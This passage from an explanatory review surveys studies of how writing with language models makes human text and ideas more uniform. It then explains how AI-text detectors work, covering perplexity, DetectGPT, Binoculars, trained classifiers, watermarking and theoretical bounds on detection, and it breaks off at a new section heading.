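An ordinary degree of accommodation could still change a language if millions of people accommodate the same partner. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of speakers, one of whom never gives up a favored word. The word spreads much further when that speaker is connected to many others than when the speaker is placed at random, and it reaches people who never talk to that speaker. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure its strength among real people.

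### Ideas a month after ChatGPT was withdrawn

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 61 students to work with or without ChatGPT on two creative tasks a day for five days. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and devised new features for a product. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the day before and the day after this period, and again about a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

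Students who used ChatGPT produced better ideas than the other group while they had it. This advantage largely disappeared when they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. Liu and colleagues used embeddings to score how close the ideas were in meaning, with 1 as identical. On the listing task, the ChatGPT group scored 0.35 at the start and the other group 0.36. During the five days with ChatGPT, the group using it scored between 0.09 and 0.16 higher. The difference was 0.03 on the first day without ChatGPT (0.36 against 0.33) and 0.06 a month later (0.39 against 0.33).

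Liu and colleagues conclude that the sameness persists, but the evidence is thin. The difference was larger after a month than after a day, though a fading habit should leave a smaller one. Scores also depend on the object used in the task. The group that never used ChatGPT ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across days, and the follow-up used a single object. On a separate measure, how widely the ideas spread on a map of meanings, the groups were identical on the first day without ChatGPT and differed only at the follow-up. Each group also had only about 30 people.

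Even a solid result here would concern ideas, since students might remember the types of answer ChatGPT gives without picking up its style. Liu and colleagues did count the strings of characters that answers shared, and the ChatGPT group shared more of them a month later (2.34 against 1.45), but people who list the same uses for a sponge will use some of the same words. There is much firmer evidence that ideas converge while people are using AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect.

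### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Some people do the opposite and drop words that might make them sound like a chatbot. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, quotes many anecdotes from people on social media who say they gave up "delve" or the em dash on purpose. This avoidance is harder to measure, because the models changed at the same time. Yakura and colleagues had successive GPT versions polish the same kind of abstract. The odds of "delve" after polishing were about 380 times the human odds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 times with GPT-4 Turbo and 40 times with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 they were 0.7 times the human odds, so GPT-5 uses the word less than people do.

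People may therefore say "delve" less because they come across it less often, or because they avoid it. Han (2026) points out in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that the podcast data cannot separate these two explanations.

Unlike abstracts, podcast conversations have no model drafts from which authors could have deleted "delve", so such deletions can't explain the fall in its use there. If people had only stopped meeting the word so often, its use should have drifted back towards the old level, but in some podcast categories it fell below that. Speakers avoiding the word is therefore the likelier explanation. The evidence is still weak, because GPT-5's tendency not to use the word could also have contributed, and the comparison series becomes less reliable the further it runs past 2022.

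Mezeklieva asked participants to edit a news article so that it read as more clearly human-written and less like an LLM, then pass it to the next participant, who did the same. The task simulated a model that had already learned the previous editors' techniques, so each person had to find new ones. Participants never ran out of ideas within the planned number of rounds. But the range of vocabulary shrank steadily from round to round, while grammatical complexity showed no comparable change.

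This is surprising, because one might expect people who want to stand out to choose fresher words. Participants judged the success of their own edits, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have agreed. It also asked people to avoid the machine's style more deliberately than most writers ever do. Still, it suggests that avoiding that style might not restore variety and could reduce it.

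### A study that could settle the question

According to Anderson and colleagues, a stronger causal claim would require following the same speakers over time, recording how much LLM text each one encounters and how they use AI, and tracking how their word choices change. If people are taking up the style, the heaviest users should change most, and their speech should shift after their exposure to LLM text changes.

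Han also proposes using model updates as a test. When a new version abruptly drops a word, the model's heaviest users should later drop it too. To separate deliberate avoidance from reduced exposure, researchers could compare words that models favor equally but that are not equally well known as signs of AI writing. If only the well-known words decline, reduced exposure cannot be the whole reason.

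Such a study would also have to measure variety, which the podcast studies don't. Han proposes checking whether people's choices among competing words and constructions become less varied with sustained exposure.

Podcast archives could supply part of the data, since many hosts have years of recordings from before ChatGPT. Researchers would also need to measure exposure to model text, using chat logs and reading histories that volunteers agree to share. Sample size is another serious obstacle. An hour of conversation contains around 9,000 words, so a person who says "delve" three times per million words would say it about once in 37 hours of talk. Researchers would need to record many people or combine the counts of many different words.

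## Experiments on people writing with a model

Counts of published text can't separate a model's effect from other changes in writing over time, or from any differences between people who choose to use a model and those who don't. An experiment can rule out both explanations by randomly assigning participants to write with or without a model. With enough participants, the groups start out with about the same skills, opinions and word preferences, so a difference in their writing comes from the model or from chance. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

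This protection applies only to the randomly assigned groups. If participants can choose not to use the model, the fair comparison is between everyone who had access to it, including those who never used it, and everyone who did not have access. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Singling out the heaviest users afterwards again compares people who made different choices. Experiments also lose some realism, since most participants are paid crowd workers who write a short text on a set topic with a tool the researchers chose.

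### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the United Kingdom write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers could not change the prompt or paste the ideas into their stories. About 88% of those with access requested at least one idea, and the analysis also includes those who requested none.

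Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4. They scored novelty and "usefulness", which meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding and computed cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this is

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

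which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They multiplied the result by 100 and compared each story with the average of the other stories in its group.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (points out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |
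| Similarity to a GPT-4 plot idea (points out of 100) | +4.29 | +4.11 |

The similarity scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.10 points, so the increases of 10.7% and 8.9% of that range were each less than one point out of 100. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites these percentages as increases in similarity itself, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

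The gains in quality went to the less creative writers. Before writing, everyone had taken a standard creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as unrelated as possible. Access to five ideas from the model raised low scorers' ratings for how well written their stories were by up to 26.6%. This brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories.

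### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment wrote their own sentences from a plot the model supplied. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested a tool that suggests wording. The participants were 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four English texts of at least 50 words, three about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 participants, GPT-4o suggested the next few words in gray whenever they paused, and they could press Tab to accept. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'.

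Without suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48. With suggestions it was 0.54. Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the two averages / standard deviation

Here *d* was 0.44. Texts also became more alike within each country (0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as separate observations, when each text appears in 24 to 36 of them. This doesn't affect the sizes of the differences.

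Suggestions seem to have moved Indian participants' writing towards unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12). With so few participants, this difference is weak evidence that the Indians' writing changed more.

Agarwal and colleagues found further evidence of this by training one classifier to tell Indian from American authors using the unaided texts and another using the assisted ones. The first was right 90.6% of the time and the second 83.5%. Suggestions that replace cultural items, such as "sushi" for "biryani", could lower accuracy on their own, so they also ran the test on the emails, which mention few such items. Accuracy was 82.9% on the unaided emails and 60.0% on the assisted ones. Of the 65 people with suggestions, 36 were Indian, so a classifier that always answered "Indian" would have been right 55% of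 the time. The suggestions had removed nearly everything in the emails that the classifier could use, though 65 emails are a small sample.

Grammatical errors, measured with a grammar checker, fell by about the same amount in both countries. Corrected grammar therefore does not seem to explain the convergence, even though most of the Indian participants were not writing in their first language. The share of distinct words in the Indian participants' texts, however, rose to the American level, so each text became more varied while the two groups became harder to tell apart.

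Some of the change was in content. When someone began writing about a favorite food, the model always suggested pizza or sushi first, and for festivals it suggested Christmas. None of the 24 Indian participants without suggestions chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts by the 36 with suggestions. One participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. A participant with suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit many festivals.

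### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of the text, and some used it only for information or advice. The other 27 were heavy users.

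GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the share from 30% to about 51%.

However, people were not randomly assigned to be heavy users. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The fair comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users took sides as often as people writing alone, the difference would then be about half as large.

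Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were just as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings, and the content of their essays as measured by embeddings, were close to those of people who wrote alone. Light use may do little harm to a writer's voice, or people with a strong voice may prefer light use.

### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

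Comparing each text with its own rewritten version also avoids comparing different kinds of people. Alongside their study of published writing, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as requests to rephrase the text or use the best syntax and grammar. The researchers then used the same five measures as before to calculate how much the texts differed from one another in complexity.

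By their summary, the variance of complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The largest drop, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories. Variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, request and collection in their main results, and ten of those drops were significant. It rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts.

Nobody in this experiment could reject a change, whereas real writers accept some suggestions and discard others. The figures therefore describe what would happen if everyone had a model rewrite whole texts and accepted the result. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes a similar experiment as an upper bound. There, a model's rewriting of research abstracts weakened the traces of the writers' native languages, and this effect was larger than the difference in those traces between abstracts from before and after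 LLMs came into use.

The three models are also old, so the percentages may not hold for the models people use in 2026.

Writing style carries information about the writer, and Sourati and colleagues tested how much of it survives. They used texts whose authors' traits were known: speeches by 710 members of the United States Congress (age, gender and party), student essays (personality), Facebook posts (moral values), and reactions to news articles (empathy). They trained classifiers to infer the traits from the original texts and then ran them on the rewritten ones. These are the average F1 scores:

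| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group (one of four) | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The classifiers lost about six points on average, and age became almost impossible to infer. In their new errors, they more often misclassified authors as older, male or Democratic, or as having stronger moral concerns or less empathy.

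Part of this loss may come from the method, because the classifiers had never seen rewritten text. A classifier trained on such text might find other traces of the author. Agarwal and colleagues retrained their classifier on assisted texts and it still lost accuracy, but it was trained to predict nationality, and their sample was much smaller.

Sourati and colleagues also checked known links between people's traits and the kinds of words they use. Some links disappeared after rewriting. Women used more negative emotion words than men in the original speeches (*d* = 0.25), but in the rewritten ones the gap was small enough to be chance (*d* = 0.09). Other links held, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words (correlation 0.190 before, 0.199 after). A few links lost statistical significance though they hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for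 example, only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Counting the links that became insignificant therefore overstates how much rewriting weakened them.

### Does editing change what a text means?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting removes style and keeps the content. The cosine similarity between an original and its rewritten version was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. As a check, four of the researchers read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and gave them an average rating of 2.97, on a scale where 3 means only minor differences.

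Abdulhai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a map of embeddings, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further, all in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been.

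Sometimes the revision changed the writer's conclusion. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to revise for grammar, Claude wrote that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently, which turned a doubt about the technology into a condition for adopting it.

The two teams measured different things. A similarity score measures how much one text changed, but it depends heavily on the subject, so an essay that reverses its conclusion may still score very high. Even different stories can score high with the embedding model Sourati and colleagues used. Wan and Kalman used the same model and found an average similarity of 0.83 among different plots about adventures on other planets, so a score of 0.95 is closer to the score for different stories of the same kind than it first appears. The check by readers helps, but it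 covered only 20 pairs, the raters were members of the team, and the texts were mostly fiction, which has no thesis to reverse.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction in which embeddings moved across many texts, which can reveal a small shift that every text shares. However, embeddings also respond to style. If a model replaces a personal anecdote with formal prose, the essay's embedding changes even when its claim is intact. Both findings can therefore be true: a rewritten text usually keeps its gist, and rewritten texts as a group shift in the same direction.

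The evidence is weakest for the claim that even light edits distort meaning. The request that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for more than a light edit. Their grammar request did test light editing, and its effects were much smaller. Without the expert's comments, the average embedding shift was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, against 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" request. On a second embedding model, adding the comments made the grammar shifts about three times as large, probably because the experts had also criticized claims and evidence. A model asked only to fix grammar seems to change meaning little on average, though it may occasionally alter a claim.

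Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, compared how people and models edit arguments to make them more suitable for a discussion. Like Abdulhai and colleagues, they found that ordinary model edits often changed the meaning notably. The models scattered many edits across the text, while people made self-contained edits that preserved its meaning. The researchers then trained a model with a reward that included keeping each edit close in meaning to the original sentence. This model suggested changes that a writer could accept or reject one by one, and after several rounds the arguments were almost as appropriate as after a full rewrite. So how much a model changes a writer's meaning depends at least partly on what developers train it to do.

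A more direct test would be to give the original and the edited version to separate readers who don't know which one they have, and ask them what the author's position is. None of these teams did that on a large scale.

### Scores and criteria in peer review

People might check a model's output more carefully when their professional reputation is at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the peer reviews of ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where a commercial detector had classified 21% of the reviews as LLM-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as LLM-generated and one classified as human-written. Because both reviews concern the same paper, differences in paper quality cannot explain a gap between them.

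LLM-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and human reviews gave 4.13. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the gap as a full point in their abstract, but these averages differ by 0.3 points, or about 7%. The reviews differed more in their criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to mention clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. The LLM reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

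Reviewers chose whether to use a model, so these figures show only an association. Those who had a model write their reviews may have known less about the topic or cared less about the outcome, and might have been lenient without one. The detector also puts some reviews in the wrong group, which would make the real gap slightly larger than the measured one.

### The average effect across experiments

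De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of *d* = 0.334, which is small by the usual standards. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece made with AI is more similar to other people's work than about 63% of pieces made without AI are. The effect held up in the researchers' checks and did not seem to come from journals preferring positive results.

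Convergence was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. People probably depend more on the suggestions they get when the problem is narrow. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the analysis found no strong evidence of differences among open exercises, writing and visual art. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect when comparing essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. They found hints that convergence persists after people stop using AI, but few studies cover either question.

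An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a far larger loss of diversity. Across 28 studies with 8,214 participants, it estimated that AI raised people's creative performance by 0.27 (Hedges' *g*) and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. Hedges' *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size, so the choice of formula cannot account for the gap between 0.86 and 0.334. The two reviews probably differ because they selected different studies. If the average depends that much on the selection, neither figure is much help in predicting the effect of any particular use of AI.

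### Ways of using a model that keep variety

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment converged because the writers' ideas all came from one fixed prompt. When they sent the same prompt to GPT-4 thirty times, the plots had an average similarity of 0.910. They then invented ten personas, fictional authors with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write thirty plots as each one. Plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 0.874, and plots by different personas 0.829.

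The personas account for only part of the drop from 0.910, because Wan and Kalman also switched models and asked for each persona's plots in a single request, which lets a model avoid repeating itself. The personas do account for the gap between 0.874 and 0.829. When participants wrote stories from these plots, their stories were as varied as those of people who wrote without AI, and there was some evidence that a single plot made participants' stories more varied.

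Dividing the work between assistants may also help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write one argumentative and one creative essay with no AI, one general assistant, or two assistants in different roles. Assistance improved the essays, and ideas varied more among writers with two assistants than among those with one. These two conditions differed in the number of assistants, their roles and the underlying models, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

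Using several companies' models might add little variety by itself. Dolan describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots and 102 people completed the same creativity tests. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Making the models choose words more randomly produced nonsense.

The effect also depends on how much of the writing people hand over. In an experiment by Chen and Chan, which Wan and Kalman summarize, people wrote advertisements using a model either as a ghostwriter or as a reviewer of their own drafts. Similarity between the advertisements rose by 60% with the ghostwriter and by 32% with the reviewer. If Chen and Chan assigned the roles at random, these participants did not choose how much help to get, unlike the light users in the essay experiment.

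Chatbot users can ask for a different persona, or write first and ask for comments afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues point out that autocomplete in an email program or browser offers neither option, because users cannot see or change the instructions behind the suggestions. Only the developer of such a tool can vary what the model suggests.

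## How detectors work and what theory says about their limits

Detection is harder than attribution, which only requires choosing among a few known models. A detector must distinguish any person's writing from any model's output, usually based on a single text. Developers have tried several approaches, which differ mainly in what they compare the text with.

### Word counts and perplexity

The simplest detectors are stylometric classifiers, which count words or grammatical forms and apply Mosteller and Wallace's method to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a naive Bayes classifier on Czech news, fiction and nonfiction paired with similar texts by GPT-4o. The classifier multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the words in a text. It correctly classified 99.2% of new texts of the same kinds, but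 it also flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as machine-written. It had probably learned how GPT-4o's prose differs from that of journalists and novelists, and academic prose also differs from theirs.

Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, requires no examples of model writing. The program looks up the probability that the model gives each token after the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

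log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural log of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were a choice among four equally likely ones.

Generated text tends to have low perplexity because a model builds it from tokens to which it assigns high probability. Using a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, Al Ali and colleagues found an average log-perplexity of 3.30 for their human texts and 2.14 for GPT-4o's (perplexities of about 27 and 8.5). A cut-off halfway between them, at 2.72, would separate these two collections well. But human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40 and the thesis abstracts 2.34, so the same cut-off would flag most of both. GPT-4o's own Wikipedia articles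 averaged 1.67. The gap between human and model text therefore appears within each genre, but a detector can't use it without a baseline for that genre.

Detectors that rely on perplexity can also mistake famous human texts for AI output. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that the Declaration of Independence has low perplexity because it is in the models' training data.

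### Comparing a text with likely alternatives

Zero-shot detectors, so called because they need no training on labeled examples, try to supply the missing baseline. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of a text and compares their probabilities with that of the original:

score = ln P(original) − average of ln P(altered version)

A model's text already consists of likely choices, so most changes make it less probable, which gives it a clearly positive score. A person's text contains more unlikely choices, so a change often lowers its probability only slightly or even raises it. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by sampling alternative tokens from a model, and a second model can score them.

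Another problem is that a detector usually has the text but not the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer has high perplexity because those words rarely occur together, even though a model wrote all of it. The method in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this with two closely related models, *p* and *q*. At each point in the text, it calculates how unpredictable the next token would be to *p* if *q* had chosen it. The average is the log-cross-perplexity:

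log-cross-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *q*(*v* | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) × ln *p*(*v* | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The score is then a ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Suppose the capybara text has a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a person's essay on a common subject has 2.9. Perplexity alone would make the essay look slightly more machine-written. If the log-cross-perplexity is 3.2 for the capybara text and 2.6 for the essay, dividing log-perplexity by log-cross-perplexity gives 0.94 and 1.12, so the capybara text now looks more machine-written. It is about as unpredictable as a model's text on that odd subject should be, while the essay is more unpredictable than its subject explains.

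*SPADE* (2026) describes a newer detection method that scores the same text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the scores. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that zero-shot methods work best with the model that wrote the text. Outsiders can't run ChatGPT or Claude on their own computers, so they have to use an open model instead. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* reports that the ratio it computes with two models also detects text from models unrelated to them.

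### Neural classifiers trained on matched texts

A neural classifier learns its own features from examples of human and model text, so the choice of examples matters. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the model's were essays, the network could separate them by subject and learn nothing about authorship. Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, therefore pair human texts with "synthetic mirrors", model texts with closely matching content. In their tests, for example, they had a model write a title for a human essay and then write an essay with that title.

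The pool of human training text held about 28 million documents dating from 2021 or earlier. Generating an AI-written mirror of each would have cost too much. It would also have improved the network little, because the network learned to classify most of the documents correctly after a few examples, and training on examples it already gets right barely changes it.

Their solution is hard-negative mining. A "negative" is a human text, and a hard negative is one that the classifier wrongly flags. The researchers train a first version, run it over the large pool of human documents and collect its false positives. Then they have models write a mirror of each one, add the pairs to the training data and train again. This focuses the training on the human writing that most resembles a model's. In the company's own test, a version trained without any emails flagged 0.8% of the emails of Enron, an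 American energy company that collapsed in 2001. But mining can correct only mistakes on the kinds of writing in the pool, so writers of other kinds of text have less protection from false positives.

Criticism of perplexity doesn't necessarily apply to these classifiers. Al Ali and colleagues compared detectors' scores with perplexity among texts from the same source and concluded that current detectors don't rely on it. The families also give very different results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on the same human-written manuscripts and got false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so a result for one detector is poor evidence about another.

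Watermarking differs from these methods because the developer changes the text as the model writes it. For example, the developer can make the model favor tokens from a "green" list that a secret rule derives from the preceding token. Someone who knows the rule can then detect the watermark by counting the green tokens, but this doesn't work on text from a model without a watermark.

### The best possible detector

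Apart from watermarking, every approach has only the wording of the finished text to work with. Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well any detector could do with that evidence, however clever its design. They treat people and a model as two sources, each of which produces every possible text *x* with some probability. The total variation distance between the sources is

TV = ½ × Σ |P(*x* from a person) − P(*x* from the model)|

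It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

Suppose only three texts were possible. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. The best rule flags the first text, which is the only one the model writes more often than people do. This rule catches 70% of the model's texts and wrongly flags 50% of people's. The gap between the two rates is 0.2, the same as the distance, and no rule can achieve a larger one:

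share of AI texts caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If people and the model wrote equally many texts, this rule would be wrong 40% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that, in general, the lowest possible error is ½ × (1 − TV).

To summarize a detector's performance over all cut-offs, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The inequality above keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner of the plot. Two sides of the triangle have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from the whole square gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

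AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even a detector with perfect knowledge of both sources would put a random pair of texts, one from each source, in the right order at most 68% of the time. For some pairs of sources, no detector can reach this bound. In the three-text example, the best AUROC is 0.605. Serious accusations require much more separation between the sources. To catch 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

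The bound is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will get harder assumes that better models produce text closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation with artificial three-token texts, where larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with web text. Because the distance between real text distributions is nearly impossible to measure, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Larger versions were closer to the web text by this measure.

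However, GPT-2 had no preference training, and the later training stages appear to make chat models' prose less like people's. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily harder to detect when it writes in its default style. The assumption is more plausible when someone is trying to avoid detection, because they can request a different style or train a model on a particular group's writing.

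### What longer texts add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance between sentences can become a large distance between texts. If the sentences are independent and TV₁ is the distance for one, then for *n* sentences

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−*c* × *n*)

where *c* is above zero unless the two sources are identical. As *n* grows, the distance approaches 1, and so does the best possible AUROC. The number of sentences needed grows in proportion to 1/TV₁², so if models halve their distance from human writing, a detector needs about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two from the same source.

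In Juzek's counts, the word "emphasize" appeared in 5.18% of GPT-4.1 mini's 12-word continuations of news sentences and in 0.016% of the human ones. If a text consists of *n* independent 12-word stretches and each contains the word with probability *p*, the chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Length of text | Chance of "emphasize" in a model's text | Chance in a person's text |
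|---|---|---|
| 12 words | 5.2% | 0.016% |
| 120 words | 41% | 0.16% |
| 600 words | 93% | 0.8% |

A rule that flags any text containing "emphasize" would catch almost none of the model's 12-word texts. At 600 words, it would catch 93% of the model's texts and wrongly flag 0.8% of people's. By the inequality above, the distance between the two sources is at least 0.05 for the short texts and at least 0.92 for the long ones. The results of Sadasivan and Chakraborty are therefore compatible, since Sadasivan's applies to a given amount of text and Chakraborty's describes the effect of adding more.

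Real detection is much harder than this example. Each of Juzek's stretches came from a different sentence, so his counts don't show how the word is distributed within one article. If the model used "emphasize" in every stretch of some articles and never in the rest, the chance of finding it would stay at 5.2% no matter how long the text was. In real articles, uses of the word are neither that clustered nor fully independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of their result for dependent sentences, which shows that a detector then needs more sentences.

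The news setting also makes the word look like stronger evidence of machine writing than it is, because journalists hardly ever used it in these sentences and writers in other fields may use it more. GPT-4.1 mini was finishing half-sentences and was set to always pick the most likely token, which is not how people use a chatbot to write an article. Other models overuse other words, and a user can delete this one. Juzek warns against using such word lists to decide who wrote a text.

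Some accounts use Chakraborty and colleagues' result to give a specific number of words needed for detection. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) says that around 500 words should be enough even when the distance between human and machine text is very small. But the theorem gives only the rate at which the required length grows as that distance shrinks. The number of words depends on the distance itself, which nobody has measured for current models.

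### Many kinds of human writing

Both results assume that human writing has one known distribution. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language don't sample from the same distribution. A detector that works well on average can therefore fail for people whose style is close to a model's.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, calculates what this implies for a university. If a share *s* of the students write within a distance *d* of the model, then

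average false-positive rate ≥ *s* × (share of AI texts caught − *d*)

Suppose 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80% of AI texts. The detector would then falsely flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of honest essays. If the university instead capped each student's risk of a false flag at 1%, and the closest student was at a distance of 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI texts.

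Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and a distance of 0.05 is a strong assumption. It means that no feature of an essay, whether vocabulary, grammar or content, differs in frequency between the student's writing and the model's by more than a few percentage points. Garland argues that such distances are plausible for some students because existing detectors have flagged many essays by non-native speakers, but concedes that a classifier's failure doesn't prove the distance is small, since a better classifier might find the difference. The inequality holds for any detector, but nobody knows how many students it affects. The distance also depends on the assignment. Students and models have less room to differ in a 500-word summary of a set article than in an essay on personal experience.

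People may also adopt the models' words, which would move human writing towards the models'. If people's use of "emphasize" rose by 25.5%, as use of the 20 most overused words did in Juzek's English news data, the chance of finding it in a person's 600-word text would increase from 0.8% to only 1.0%. A tenfold rise would bring it to 7.7%. Adoption on the scale seen so far is a small problem for a marker this strong, though it could be a larger one for weaker markers.

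### Texts with more than one author

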